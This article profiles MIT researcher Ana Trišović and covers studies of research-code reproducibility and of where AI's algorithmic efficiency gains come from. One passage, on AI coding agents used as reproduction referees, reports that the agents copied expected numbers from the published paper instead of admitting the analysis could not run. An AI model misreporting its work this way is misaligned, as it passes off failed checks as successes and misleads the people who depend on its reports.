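# Ana Trišović on algorithmic progress and AI's role in science

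## Trišović's career and the tests of whether research code runs

Ana Trišović is a research scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), where she works in FutureTech, a group within the Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory (CSAIL). Her name is spelled Trisovic on her papers. In her recent work on artificial intelligence (AI), she and her colleagues use small training experiments to study the sources of efficiency gains, which let developers reach a given level of performance with much less computation than they once needed. They also study how scientists use AI models by classifying citations in half a million papers. Before either project, she spent years studying whether other people can repeat a published result when they have the data and the code.

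Trišović took undergraduate degrees in computer science and mechanical engineering in Serbia, according to a profile in MIT News. In 2012 she took a free online MIT course in data analysis with the programming language Python, which her own school did not offer. She then moved to the University of Cambridge and to CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, and finished a doctorate in computer science in 2018. According to the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Ana Trisovic*, she went on to work with the library and the Energy Policy Institute at the University of Chicago, and at Harvard, first at the Institute for Quantitative Social Science and later at the School of Public Health.

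FutureTech draws on computer science, economics and management to identify trends in computing that create risks or opportunities for economic growth. Neil Thompson is one of the group's five leads, according to MIT CSAIL's *Ana Trisovic*. Trišović studies the democratization of AI there, including what open-source AI means for science. She told MIT News that this continues her earlier work in "the science of science", the study of how research operates.

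### Basic terms

A language model is a very large mathematical function. Its **parameters** are adjustable numbers, which training changes step by step until the model predicts text well. **Compute** is the amount of calculation that training uses, counted in floating-point operations (FLOPs), each roughly one addition or multiplication. Adding parameters or training text increases the compute used.

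**Algorithmic progress** is improvement in training methods that lets a model reach the same performance with less compute. If an old method needs 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs to reach some score and a new one needs 10¹⁸, the new method has a compute-equivalent gain of 3. Buying more chips can also produce better models, but it does so by adding compute.

A **foundation model** is one that a developer trains once, at high cost, and others reuse or adapt for many tasks. An **open-weight** model is one whose developer publishes the trained parameters, or weights, for anyone to download and modify. Users of a closed model send requests to the developer's servers and never hold the weights.

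**Reproducibility** means that someone else can run the same code on the same data and get the same results. It is a weaker standard than replication, in which researchers collect new data and check whether the finding holds.

### What CERN had to preserve

Trišović's doctoral work concerned LHCb, one of the four particle detectors at CERN's Large Hadron Collider, whose physicists study the asymmetry between matter and antimatter. Outsiders cannot build a second collider to check LHCb's measurements, so they have to use the stored data. Trisovic (2016), in *Data Preservation project at the LHCb experiment at CERN*, listed what the experiment therefore had to keep: real and simulated data, software with its documentation, and the resulting analyses and publications.

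Trišović's thesis, *Data preservation and reproducibility at the LHCb experiment at CERN* (2018), began with a gap in that record. Information about how software had processed the datasets was scattered across the experiment's computing systems, and its links to the datasets were obscure. Trišović built a graph database to hold this information. The nodes represented data with their processing information, software and computing environment, and the edges represented dependencies between nodes. With this database she could recreate the LHCb environment inside a virtual container, a sealed package that holds a program and the software it needs, and run the data processing again on cloud machines. The resulting collision events were identical to the official LHCb data.

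The rest of the thesis dealt with the physicists' own analyses. Trišović added a service to Gaudi, the LHCb software framework, that lets analysts store the processing configuration inside the dataset. *Provenance tracking in the LHCb software* (Trisovic, Jones and colleagues, 2019) covers the same subject; provenance is the record of where data came from and what happened to them. She also tried to repeat the major parts of one physics analysis from public and internal documentation, and found specific gaps in that documentation. For CERN Analysis Preservation, a closed portal where the collider's experiments store their work, she helped build the function that keeps source code and container images in one place.

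Open data alone would not have solved these problems. Trišović co-authored "Open is not enough", a 2019 article in *Nature Physics*, and CERN Courier's *Open science* (2019) presents the case as people at the laboratory saw it. A reader who downloads a dataset still needs the software, the computing environment, and runnable scripts that show the steps of the analysis. Researchers have to capture all this from the start, because it is often too late to reconstruct it after publication. This matters more now that more data is public. According to *Data Preservation in High Energy Physics* (2026), LHCb released its full first run of proton collisions in 2023, about 800 terabytes, and a newer service gives the public access to more than 4 petabytes.

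### Re-running the code in Harvard Dataverse

At Harvard, Trišović turned from one large experiment to thousands of small projects. Harvard Dataverse is a public repository where researchers, most of them social scientists, deposit the data and code behind their papers. They usually prepare these bundles, called replication packages, without help from a curator. *A large-scale study on research code quality and execution* (2022) tested what happens when a stranger downloads a package and tries to run it. Trišović was the first author, with Matthew Lau, Thomas Pasquier and Mercè Crosas.

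They chose code in R, a free statistical language. They retrieved 2,109 of the 2,170 packages containing R code; the others had restricted access or faulty encodings. The retrieved packages, published between 2010 and July 2020, held 9,078 R files. Each package ran on a cloud machine in a clean environment, without the files and settings on the original researcher's computer. The environment had three versions of R (3.2, 3.6 and 4.0), each with about 200 popular libraries, the add-on code that R scripts load for tasks such as plotting. Each file could run for up to one hour and each package for up to five hours.

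A file counted as a success if it ran to the end under at least one of three versions of R, and as an error if it failed under all three. If it ran out of time under some version and succeeded under none, it counted as a timeout. Trišović and colleagues excluded timeouts from the success rate because some of those scripts would have finished if given days or weeks.

They ran the code both as deposited and after an automatic cleaning step, which was deliberately simple:

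- R scripts often begin with the command `setwd`, which points to a folder on the author's own computer. The cleaning program made it point to the folder with the downloaded files.
- The program cut long file paths down to the bare file name, so that "/Dropbox/my_datafile.csv" became "my_datafile.csv". This worked because all of a package's files sat in one folder.
- It converted the scripts to ASCII, the plainest text encoding.
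- Where a script loaded a library, the program added an instruction to install the library if it was missing.

| Outcome (number of R files) | Original code | After cleaning | Best of both runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 952 | 1,472 | 1,581 |
| Error | 2,878 | 2,223 | 1,238 |
| Timeout | 3,829 | 3,719 | 5,790 |
| Success rate without timeouts | 25% | 40% | 56% |

These numbers do not quite match the abstract, which gives failure rates of 74% at first and 56% after cleaning. The table implies 75% and 60%, and the only 56% in it is a *success* rate for the two runs combined. The text also puts the gain from cleaning at about 10%, while the table shows 15 percentage points. The discrepancy barely affects the first-run figure, which later papers usually cite. The figure after cleaning is less certain, but the counts give 60%.

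The 56% success rate in the last column also needs caution. Only 109 more files succeeded than in the cleaned run, and the rate seems to be higher mostly because the calculation excludes files that failed in one run and timed out in the other. Timeouts are a problem for the whole study, since about half the files in each run timed out. Trišović and colleagues acknowledge that they picked needlessly large cloud machines, which used up their resources.

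Cleaning removed every error caused by `setwd` and many caused by libraries. Most of the files that still failed then hit errors that were harder to fix, such as missing folders, libraries that would not install, or libraries whose current version no longer worked with the script. Another frequent error was "object not found", which R prints when a script uses a variable that does not exist, often because a file is missing or the code is incomplete.

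The packages contained little that could have prevented this. Of these, 57% had a documentation file, but only two used renv, a tool that records which library versions a project depends on. The team found no libraries for testing code or tracking provenance. R automatically installs the newest version of a library, so a script can fail years later even if nobody has changed it. Still, the team found no significant correlation between the version of R and the year of a package's release.

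Some scripts also have to run in a fixed order, which the program could not detect. In the worst case, it ran the first step last, and every script but one failed. This probably did not affect the overall results much. At least one file ran in 45% of packages (648 of 1,447), close to the 40% of individual files that ran, which suggests that most scripts do not depend on others.

Trisovic and colleagues sorted journals with more than 30 packages by whether they had no data policy, encouraged sharing, required it, reviewed the material, or verified that it reproduced the published results. The three with the strictest policies, *Political Science Research and Methods*, the *American Journal of Political Science* and *Political Analysis*, had the highest success rates. This is a correlation among a small number of journals, and careful authors may prefer strict ones. Across all journal collections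 the rate was 42%, barely above the overall 40%, so a link to a journal made little difference by itself. Among research fields, health and life sciences had the highest rate and physics the lowest, but the team warned against generalizing because several fields had very few files and physicists mostly keep their data elsewhere.

A script can run without errors and still print a different number from the one in the paper. To check for this, the team drew three packages at random from the 127 in which every file had run. In the first, the new output matched the old except for small differences in some decimals. The second printed two correlation coefficients but could not save its plot, and the third printed its estimates without errors or warnings. Three packages are far too few to estimate a rate. Trišović and colleagues cite a much larger study, in which João Pimentel and others collected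 more than 860,000 Jupyter notebooks (documents that mix code, text and results) from the code-sharing site GitHub. About 24% ran to the end, and only about 4% gave the results already stored in them.

### Later studies, and why their rates differ so much

Saju, Holtdirk and colleagues (2025) found a similar success rate in *Computational Reproducibility of R Code Supplements on OSF*, which examined 296 R projects on the Open Science Framework, another public repository. Files from 32 projects had disappeared. All but three of the remaining 264 projects lacked a file listing the libraries they needed, so the team wrote a program that inferred the libraries from the code and built a container for each project. The team then ran 460 scripts, and 119 (26%) finished. Missing packages accounted for 26% of the failures, invalid file paths for 19%, and missing objects or functions for 18%. The sample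 is much smaller than the Dataverse sample, but it shows that most scripts still fail after their environment is rebuilt automatically.

The figures are much higher when people do the re-running. *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (Center for Open Science, 2026) gives the main results of the SCORE program, in which 865 researchers tested the credibility of social and behavioural science. Data were available for only 24% of 600 papers from 2009 to 2018. Of 143 papers that analysts tested, 54% reproduced precisely and 74% at least approximately. These rates rose to 77% and 91% for papers with shared data and code, and fell to 11% and 38% where analysts had to rebuild the dataset from public sources. *Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioural sciences*, by Miske, Abatayo and colleagues, is the accepted manuscript of the same study,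 and its numbers differ slightly. It also reports a measure closer to Trišović's test: about 63% of papers with data and code reproduced with little more effort than running the code.

*Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research* (2026), a project of the Institute for Replication, reports the highest rate for a whole sample, not broken down by what the authors shared. Its teams reworked 110 articles from 2022 and 2023 and reproduced the published results 85% of the time. They fixed file paths and added missing libraries without counting either problem as a failure, whereas a single wrong path was enough to fail a script in the first Dataverse run. The articles also came from 12 leading journals that require authors to share materials, and the teams call the sample highly selective.

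The 25% and 85% figures are compatible because 25% is roughly the success rate for automated runs of ordinary deposits without help, while 85% is what a competent person achieves with a good journal's packages after an initial tidy-up. The newer project also strengthens the finding on journal policy, because it follows journals over time. The share of papers with a replication package rose from 59% in 2014 to nearly 90% in 2021–2023, and at journals that appointed a data editor, much of the improvement came within the first year.

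### Whether language models can do the repairs

Much of the tidying-up is routine, and language models can now do a good part of it. For *Automating Computational Reproducibility in Social Science*, Shah, Hopfgartner and Bleier (2026) made 130 test cases by deliberately adding errors to copies of five R studies that had reproduced fully. They chose the errors from catalogues of real failures, including the Dataverse study. A repair counted only if the script reproduced the original outputs. Success rates ranged from 31% to 79% when a model received the script and error log and had up to five attempts to correct the script, and from 69% to 96% when the model worked as an agent that could open files, edit them and re-run the analysis itself.

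The underlying model explains little of that gap. With Qwen3-Coder in both setups, the success rate on simple errors rose from 53% with the fullest prompt to 96% inside the agent program Claude Code, and on cases with missing analytical steps it rose from 54% to 82%. Being able to look around and try again evidently helps a lot. However, all the faults were introduced artificially, and the cases came from only five studies.

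Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*, tested agents on 221 results from 54 papers, using real replication packages whose missing libraries and hard-coded file paths had been left unrepaired. Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6, got 93.4% of the results right, and OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.3-Codex, got 62.1%. Claude Code repaired every package well enough to obtain an answer, while Codex produced no answer for 17.8% of the tasks. Claude Code got every result right in 78.0% of the papers, and Codex did so in 35.8%. Nearly all the tasks had first passed three identical runs by hand, so the scores measure the agents' skill and not how much of social science reproduces.

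Part of that experiment shows a risk of using agents as referees. Ten of the tasks were impossible because data or code was missing, and both agents correctly identified all ten. When Alizadeh and colleagues also supplied the published paper, accuracy on these tasks dropped to 63.3% for Claude Code and 90.0% for Codex. The agents tended to copy the expected number from the paper instead of reporting that the analysis could not run. This makes a failed reproduction look like a success, which is worse than reporting an error.

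Agents do less well in some other fields. In *Can Coding Agents Reproduce Findings in Computational Materials Science?* (2026), the best combination, Claude Code with an Opus model, succeeded in 53% of cases. Some tasks required the agent to work from the paper without the original code, so the results are only roughly comparable with those from social science.

Other teams have used language models to check whether code and paper agree, which the Dataverse study could check only in a sample. Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro (2026), in *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research*, processed 4,452 replication packages from five economics journals and flagged discrepancies in 3,460 articles or their appendices (78%). A flag may mark anything from a slip in an appendix to a wrong main result, so this figure does not estimate how many conclusions fail. Iversen,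 Nasri and colleagues, in *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*, checked 100 papers from one of machine learning's main conferences. Code was available for 87 of them, but the agent could locate the code behind every result it traced in only 8 papers. Eleven researchers reviewed 120 of the agent's findings and judged 1.7% incorrect and 10% either incorrect or trivial.

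AI now writes research code too, and that code can have the same faults. *AI-Generated Code Is Not Reproducible (Yet)* (2025) describes a test much like Trišović's, which ran projects written by coding agents in a clean environment with only the libraries and instructions the agents had supplied. The code ran for 89.2% of Python projects, 61.9% of JavaScript projects and 44.0% of Java projects.

Researchers may not need a language model to find the most common faults. The 20% Statistician's *Automatic computational reproducibility checks with Metacheck* (2026) presents a tool whose reproducibility check uses fixed rules and can run on a researcher's own computer before the code goes public. It looks for absolute file paths, libraries that the script never loads and files that the author forgot to share. These are much the same mistakes that stopped the scripts in Dataverse.

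## Small training experiments on the sources of algorithmic progress

At FutureTech, Trišović co-authored *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025), a study that also re-runs old methods, in this case the designs and training recipes of earlier language models. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) had estimated in *Algorithmic progress in language models* that better algorithms made training about 22,000 times more efficient between 2014 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to find out which inventions produced that gain. In small models, the inventions they tested accounted for a factor of about 8.

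### Where the 22,000 comes from

Ho and colleagues fitted an equation to test results they had gathered for 231 language models, mostly from other people's papers. They did not train old and new models side by side. The results concern loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in text. Loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token. A loss of 5.3 is as bad as guessing evenly among about 200 tokens, and a loss of 4.4 is as bad as guessing among about 81.

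Their equation starts from a known scaling law, a formula for how loss falls as models and datasets grow:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the irreducible loss, which no model can remove because text is partly unpredictable, and the other letters are constants. Ho and colleagues let the effective values of N and D grow exponentially with the year of publication, so a newer model is treated as if it had more parameters and training text than it did. They use the growth rate that best fits the data as their measure of algorithmic progress.

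Ho and colleagues found that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every 8 months, with a 90% confidence interval of roughly 2 to 22 months. Their median across many versions of the equation was 7.5 months, which gives 14.4 halvings in nine years, or a gain of about 22,000 times (2^14.4). Errors in the halving time compound, so a halving time of 22 months would give a gain of only about 30 times over the same period.

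Ho and colleagues called the 22,000-fold gain a naive extrapolation. They had not directly observed even a 10,000-fold gain in their data, and they warned that some inventions may help more at larger scales. Their method also cannot separate the effects of better algorithms from those of better training data. Gundlach and colleagues cite the 22,000-fold gain for 2012–2023, but Ho and colleagues calculated it from 2014. At the same rate, including the two earlier years would make the gain about nine times larger.

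Neil Thompson co-authored both papers, so the second is partly a follow-up by the same group. His co-authors on it are Hans Gundlach, Alex Fogelson, Jayson Lynch, Trišović, Jonathan Rosenfeld and Anmol Sandhu. They released it in November 2025 and revised it in November 2026. They also presented it at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). Trišović advised, designed figures and edited, so the experiments are mainly her colleagues' work.

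### Compute-equivalent gain as a function

Researchers usually report an invention's compute-equivalent gain as one number, but Gundlach and colleagues define it as a function of compute, f(C). If training a model with the old method takes compute C, the new method reaches the same loss with C/f(C).

Suppose that f(C) is always 3. The new method then needs 10¹⁵ FLOPs to match an old run of 3 × 10¹⁵, and 10²¹ to match an old run of 3 × 10²¹, so one small experiment is enough to find the gain at every scale. But if f(C) changes with compute, the invention is a **scale-dependent improvement**. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) gives the example of a method with a gain of 2 at 10¹⁵ FLOPs and 1,000 at 10²⁵. A researcher who tested it only at the smaller scale would badly underestimate its gain at the larger one. If the old method stops improving before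 it reaches the new method's loss, there is no gain to calculate.

### Changing one component at a time

Gundlach and colleagues began with ablations, experiments that change one component of a working system and measure the effect. They used a small Transformer, the 2017 network design that underlies today's large language models. It had 3.6 million parameters, compared with about 124 million in the smallest version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model.

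They trained each variant on C4, a collection of web text, with 20 tokens per parameter. They tried at least three learning rates per variant, which set how far a training step moves the parameters. They then compared the compute each variant needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest that all of them achieved.

| Component | Older choice | Newer choice | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|---|
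| Activation function | GeLU | SwiGLU | 1.17 |
| Position encoding | Sinusoidal | Rotary | 1.44 |
| Placement of normalization | After each block | Before each block | 1.87 |
| Type of normalization | Layer normalization | RMSNorm | 1.09 |
| Optimizer | SGD | AdamW | 1.67 |
| Learning-rate schedule | Linear or inverse square-root decay | Cosine decay | Under 5% difference |

The activation function is the formula that turns a unit's input into its output. Position encoding gives the network information about the order of the tokens. Normalization rescales the numbers that pass between layers, which keeps training stable. The optimizer is the rule for updating the parameters. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) uses the same step size for all parameters, while AdamW adapts the step size for each one.

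Some of these gains depend on the setup. The training sequences were only 128 tokens long, and Gundlach and colleagues expect the benefit of rotary encoding to vary with sequence length. Other studies have put that benefit between 10% and 70%. SGD did this well only when tuned with settings from a recent study that had nearly closed the gap with AdamW. The team found it almost impossible to scale up a Transformer trained with SGD at batch sizes above 128.

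An invention can be important even if its gain in this table is small. Several of these components make training more stable, which may matter more in a long and expensive run than saving a few percent of compute. FlashAttention, a faster way to carry out one of the Transformer's main operations, saves time and energy without changing the number of FLOPs, so it would show no gain on this measure.

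### Why the gains do not multiply

Earlier estimates generally assumed that gains multiply, so that a twofold and a threefold improvement together give a sixfold one. Gundlach and colleagues tested this with a "Retro Transformer", which combines the older activation function, position encoding, normalization and learning-rate schedule. It keeps AdamW, so the optimizer doesn't affect the comparison. Multiplying the first four gains in the table gives about 3.4, and including the schedule raises the predicted gain to 3.55. In the experiment, the Modern Transformer was only 1.33 times as efficient as the Retro one.

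They made the same comparison with a **long short-term memory network (LSTM)**, the main language-model design before the Transformer. Multiplying the separate gains, including the switch from the LSTM to the Retro Transformer, gives a predicted gain of 21.7. The measured gain from the LSTM to the Modern Transformer was 7.9.

Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Ford Model T engine into a modern car. The engine would probably run worse than in its original car, because the other parts don't suit it. Similarly, an old component may perform unusually badly in a modern Transformer, so an ablation that swaps it in would exaggerate how much the newer component contributed.

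Part of the shortfall may come from how the team measured the combined gains. The 1.33 and 7.9 come from lines fitted to models of many sizes. When the team used individual training curves instead, the gains were 2.7 and 5.9. The 2.7 is much closer to the predicted 3.55 but still below it, so the size of the shortfall is unclear.

### What the ablations left out

Some improvements are hard to test in tiny models, so Gundlach and colleagues took estimates from other studies. They put the gain from mixture-of-experts models, in which only some parts of the network process each token, at no more than a factor of 2. An inefficient tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, can raise training costs by 68%. For data, they cite a large comparison in which most common web datasets were within a factor of 3 of each other.

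Together, these estimates add a factor of just under 10, which raises the small-scale total from 7.9 to about 76. The figure of 22,000 is still almost 300 times larger. The total of 76 may be too high, because it multiplies gains that probably overlap. It is also well above the gain of 30 at the slow end of Ho and colleagues' interval, so noise in the original estimate could account for some of the gap.

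Other evidence suggests that 76 is too low. In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, Gundlach (2026) looked at the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a GPT-2-sized model to a fixed loss as fast as possible. The contest's rate of improvement implies a gain of 6.77 for 2019–2023, compared with the 2.85 predicted from the original paper's experiments. Gundlach suspects that contestants over-optimized for the benchmark and that some of their tricks would not work in larger models, but also that the paper missed some inventions. The mixture-of-experts figure may also be wrong for larger models. Forethought cites two later studies that estimate gains of 7 at 10²² FLOPs and 20 at 10²⁰, and in both studies the gain rises with compute.

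Data is probably the most serious omission. Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on it because loss depends on the text being predicted, which makes datasets hard to compare. An experiment published on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's website, *pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), avoided this problem by scoring models on ten benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions. It combined training recipes and public datasets from 2019 to 2025. At 10¹⁹ FLOPs, the newest data gave a gain of 12.0 over the oldest, compared with 3.7 for the newest recipe.

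Those two gains do not multiply either. Their product is 44, but the joint improvement was 1.57 times a year, or about 15 times over the six years. The benchmarks also affect the result. Models trained on the Pile, a varied dataset with computer code, patents and legal opinions, scored worse than models trained on an older collection of ordinary web pages, probably because the benchmark questions were about everyday English. Careful filtering may also help small models more than large ones, which have the capacity to learn from lower-quality text.

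### Training at several sizes

Gundlach and colleagues then looked for gains that grow with compute. They trained the Modern Transformer, the Retro Transformer and the LSTM at a range of sizes. An LSTM reads one token at a time and carries information forward in a fixed-size memory, whereas a Transformer can refer back to any earlier token. The Transformers ranged from about 1.6 million to 29 million parameters, and the largest LSTM had 20.5 million.

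The team trained all the models on the C4 dataset with the same tokenizer, using 40 tokens per parameter. For each design, the team tested eight learning rates at 11 sizes in short runs and used the trend to set the rate for the full runs. The final experiments took three days on eight V100 graphics processors, and the code is public.

For each design, they took the lowest loss reached at each level of compute, subtracted an irreducible loss of 1.9, and fitted the rest to a power law:

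L − 1.9 = A × C^(−α)

The exponent α measures how quickly the loss falls as compute grows. It was 0.093 for the Modern Transformer, 0.089 for the Retro Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. With ten times as much compute, the reducible part of the loss falls by about 19% for either Transformer and about 14% for the LSTM.

This difference makes the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grow with compute. Setting the two fitted laws to the same loss gives a gain f(C) proportional to C^(1 − 0.067/0.093), or about C^0.28, where C is the LSTM's compute. Each tenfold increase in C therefore nearly doubles the gain. The same calculation for the Retro and Modern Transformers gives an exponent of about 0.04, so a tenfold increase raises the gain by only 10%.

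The Modern Transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM at a loss of 5.3 and 29 times as efficient at 4.4. The figures in the first version of the paper were 6.28 and 26. The 29 seems to come from extending the LSTM's fitted line to about eight times the compute of the largest LSTM run. That run used about 10¹⁷ FLOPs, by the usual estimate of six per parameter per token, and the fitted line reaches a loss of only about 4.8 there. At that loss the Transformer is about 16 times as efficient, so its advantage roughly doubled within the range of the experiments.

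The 7.9 is close to an earlier estimate by Ho and colleagues, whose preprint gave the Transformer a compute-equivalent gain of 7.2, with a 95% confidence interval of 3.3 to 45.7. Their estimate was for models trained with 10²⁵ FLOPs, and their equation assumed that the Transformer always lowers the reducible loss by the same proportion. They got nearly the same gain, 6.6, at 10²² FLOPs. In the newer experiments, the gain was similar at around 10¹⁵ FLOPs and grew as compute increased.

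Most of the smaller inventions do not seem to behave this way. Transformers trained with SGD improved at a similar rate to those trained with AdamW, although SGD was less stable. Gundlach found no strong scale dependence among the speedrun tricks, and some worked slightly better in smaller models. But the team did not run a separate scaling test for every component. The Retro Transformer changes four components at once, so a benefit that grows with scale in one could mask a shrinking benefit in another.

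The LSTM result depends on how well the team tuned the older design. They started from a strong 2017 recipe and removed dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. Removing it lowered one LSTM's loss from 6.5 to 5.9. They used a single layer because a two-layer version did worse at every size they tested. Still, they found very little research on scaling LSTMs and acknowledge that better settings could narrow the gap or even change the exponent. The exponent's statistical error of only about 0.001 does not include this uncertainty.

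The Transformer exponents are better supported. Another group using the same tokenizer and slightly different data found values from 0.092 to 0.106. A well-known DeepMind study found 0.154 with a different tokenizer and dataset, so even a well-tested design does not have one universal exponent. The short training sequences could also have helped the LSTM, since Transformers may have a larger advantage on long texts. The models were tiny, so Gundlach and colleagues have to extend the LSTM line by about eight orders of magnitude to estimate the gain at 10²⁵ FLOPs.

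## What the experiments imply for large models and who gains

Gundlach and colleagues' largest Transformer run used about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOPs. To explain progress in models far larger than they could train, they extended their fitted curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOPs. This was their estimate of the typical training compute for a notable model in 2023, based on a trend of 4.1-fold growth per year. By this extrapolation, better algorithms made training about 3,360 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, and most of the gain came from two changes that help more as compute grows.

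### Extending the curves to 2023

The main comparison is between the LSTM and the Retro Transformer, the version with older components. Their fitted losses above the irreducible 1.9 are:

Retro Transformer: 74.9 × C^(−0.089)

LSTM: 39.7 × C^(−0.067)

The Transformer's advantage at a given compute C is how many times as much compute the LSTM needs to reach the same loss, which can be found by solving the LSTM formula for that loss. At 10¹⁶ FLOPs the Transformer's loss is 2.82 above the floor, and the LSTM needs about 1.4 × 10¹⁷ FLOPs to match it, or 14 times as much. At 1.3 × 10²² FLOPs the Transformer's loss is 0.81 above the floor, and the LSTM needs about 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOPs, or 1,400 times as much. These ratios are a reader's calculations from rounded coefficients, and the paper's figure for the larger scale is 1,309.

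The figure of 14 lies close to the range of the experiments, but the figure of 1,400 requires extending the Transformer curve by about five orders of magnitude and the LSTM curve by about eight. Anson Ho, lead author of the 22,000-fold estimate, discussed the first version of the paper in a newsletter for the research group Epoch AI and described its method as "heroically extrapolating out five orders of magnitude". Ho is concerned that the Transformer's advantage may grow at a different rate at larger scales.

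Other estimates allow a partial check of the extrapolation at an intermediate scale. At 2017 compute levels, the curves give the Transformer a gain of about 77. Gundlach and colleagues compare this with another group's estimate of 20 to 50 at around 10¹⁹ FLOPs, and with a figure of 60 that they attribute to Ho and colleagues, whose preprint gave 7.2. The extrapolation is therefore at the high end even at this scale.

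### From Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's

The other scale-dependent change is in how developers divide compute between model size and training data. With a fixed amount of compute, a larger model has to train on less text.

In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended spending most additional compute on larger models. Under their rule, ten times as much compute means about 5.4 times as many parameters but only 1.9 times as many tokens. In 2022, DeepMind researchers found that parameters and tokens should grow at about the same rate, which became known as the Chinchilla rule after their model. Later studies traced Kaplan's error to using small test models, leaving some parameters out of the count, and keeping the warm-up period the same length in every run.

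Gundlach and colleagues did not test this change by training models. They assumed that DeepMind's published formula for loss was correct and calculated how much worse a developer would do by following Kaplan's rule. At 1.3 × 10²² FLOPs, their formulas give these results:

| Rule | Parameters | Training tokens | Loss above the floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan | 50 billion | 43 billion | 0.53 |
| Chinchilla | 5.8 billion | 370 billion | 0.43 |

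A developer following the Chinchilla rule could reach the Kaplan model's loss with about 3.5 × 10²¹ FLOPs, a 3.7-fold gain in compute efficiency. By the same formulas, the two rules are almost equally good near 10¹⁹ FLOPs, but the gain reaches about 7-fold at 10²³, so Kaplan's mistake wasted a larger share of compute as models grew.

The calculation assumes that developers followed Kaplan's rule before 2022 and the Chinchilla rule afterwards. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows which rule developers followed for many of the models.

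### The total and its uncertainty

The estimate for 2023 has three factors:

- 352 for the change from LSTMs to Transformers that follow Kaplan's rule
- 3.7 for the change to the Chinchilla rule
- 2.6 for changes that help about equally at every scale, which is roughly a factor of 2 for mixture-of-experts models multiplied by 1.3 for the newer Transformer components

Their product is about 3,360, allowing for rounding. The 352 comes from dividing the 1,309 by 3.7, not from a separate measurement, so an error in the Kaplan calculation would affect each change's share of the gain but not the total.

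Gundlach and colleagues compare the factors on a logarithmic scale, so that gains that multiply can be added. On this scale, the switch to the Transformer makes up 72% of the total and the Chinchilla rule about 16%, which gives the paper's figure of 88% for scale-dependent changes. The team left better data and tokenizers out of the total because they considered the available estimates too uncertain.

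A 3,360-fold gain over eleven years averages about 2.1 times a year. It is 6.5 times smaller than the 22,000-fold estimate. The team thinks the gap could reflect better data, better tokenizers, many small inventions or errors in the exponents. The gap would be closer to 60 times if Ho and colleagues' rate, which they applied only from 2014, also held in the two earlier years.

The total gain has changed considerably between versions. Gundlach and colleagues gave 6,930 for 2012–2023 in their ICML abstract, about twice the current figure. Some commentators cite more than 20,000, which comes from the first version and covers the period to 2025. In a summary of that version, MIT FutureTech attributed 91% of the gains at 2 × 10²³ FLOPs to the two scale-dependent changes. That share, unlike the total, has barely changed.

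The total is unstable because extrapolating this far magnifies small changes in an exponent. The exponents of the Modern Transformer and the LSTM differ by 0.026. If that gap were 25% larger or smaller, with the measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOPs held fixed, the total could range from 485 to 35,860. Without that fixed point, the range is 17 to 2.16 million, but this wider range is less informative because changing the gap then also alters the predicted losses at scales where the team has measurements.

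A 25% change in the gap is much larger than the statistical error on either exponent, but that error doesn't account for how well the team tuned the LSTM. The 3,360 figure is therefore a rough order of magnitude at best. The range of 485 to 35,860 includes 22,000, so the extrapolation is compatible with the older estimate, but also with much slower progress. In all these scenarios, the two scale-dependent changes still account for most of the gain.

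### Progress compared with what?

If gains depend on scale, the rate of progress also depends on which older method researchers use for comparison. Alex Fogelson came up with this part of the paper.

Suppose a developer trains a new mixture-of-experts Transformer every year, using the same design but 4.1 times as much compute as the year before. The models' compute-equivalent gain over LSTMs grows by about 63% a year, because the Transformer's advantage widens as compute increases, but their gain over dense Transformers, in which the whole network processes every token, stays at 2. The comparison with LSTMs therefore shows rapid exponential progress even though nobody has invented anything after the first year.

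This matters for forecasts because a researcher who measures progress against a fixed old method could keep finding large gains even if developers learned nothing that would improve their current models. The figure of exactly zero depends on assuming that mixture-of-experts models always have a twofold advantage, and later evidence has called that assumption into question.

It is less clear that this effect produced the 22,000-fold estimate. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Steven Byrnes (2026) argued that Ho and colleagues had in effect counted the Transformer's widening lead over the LSTM as continuing progress. A commenter on the essay objected that most of the models in Ho and colleagues' data came after the Transformer and varied in both date and size, so the statistical method should have found no progress among them if later Transformers were no better than earlier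 ones with the same compute. The commenter also admitted that the results are very noisy because compute and date rise together so closely in the data. Gundlach and colleagues have shown only that scale-dependent changes could explain much of the estimate.

### Whether 22,000 is the right target

The older estimate may also be wrong because Ho and colleagues' equation treats all developers in a given year as having equally good algorithms, as Whitfill (2025) pointed out in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*. In reality, some developers have better algorithms than others, and the quality of a developer's algorithms may affect how much data and compute it uses.

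The bias could go either way. If developers with better algorithms also train on more data, the equation attributes some of the algorithms' benefit to the data and understates progress. If their algorithms let them compete with less data, the equation overstates progress. In Whitfill's simulations, where true progress was set at 45% a year, a correlation of 0.5 between dataset size and algorithm quality produced an estimate of 16.5%, and a correlation of −0.5 produced 93%.

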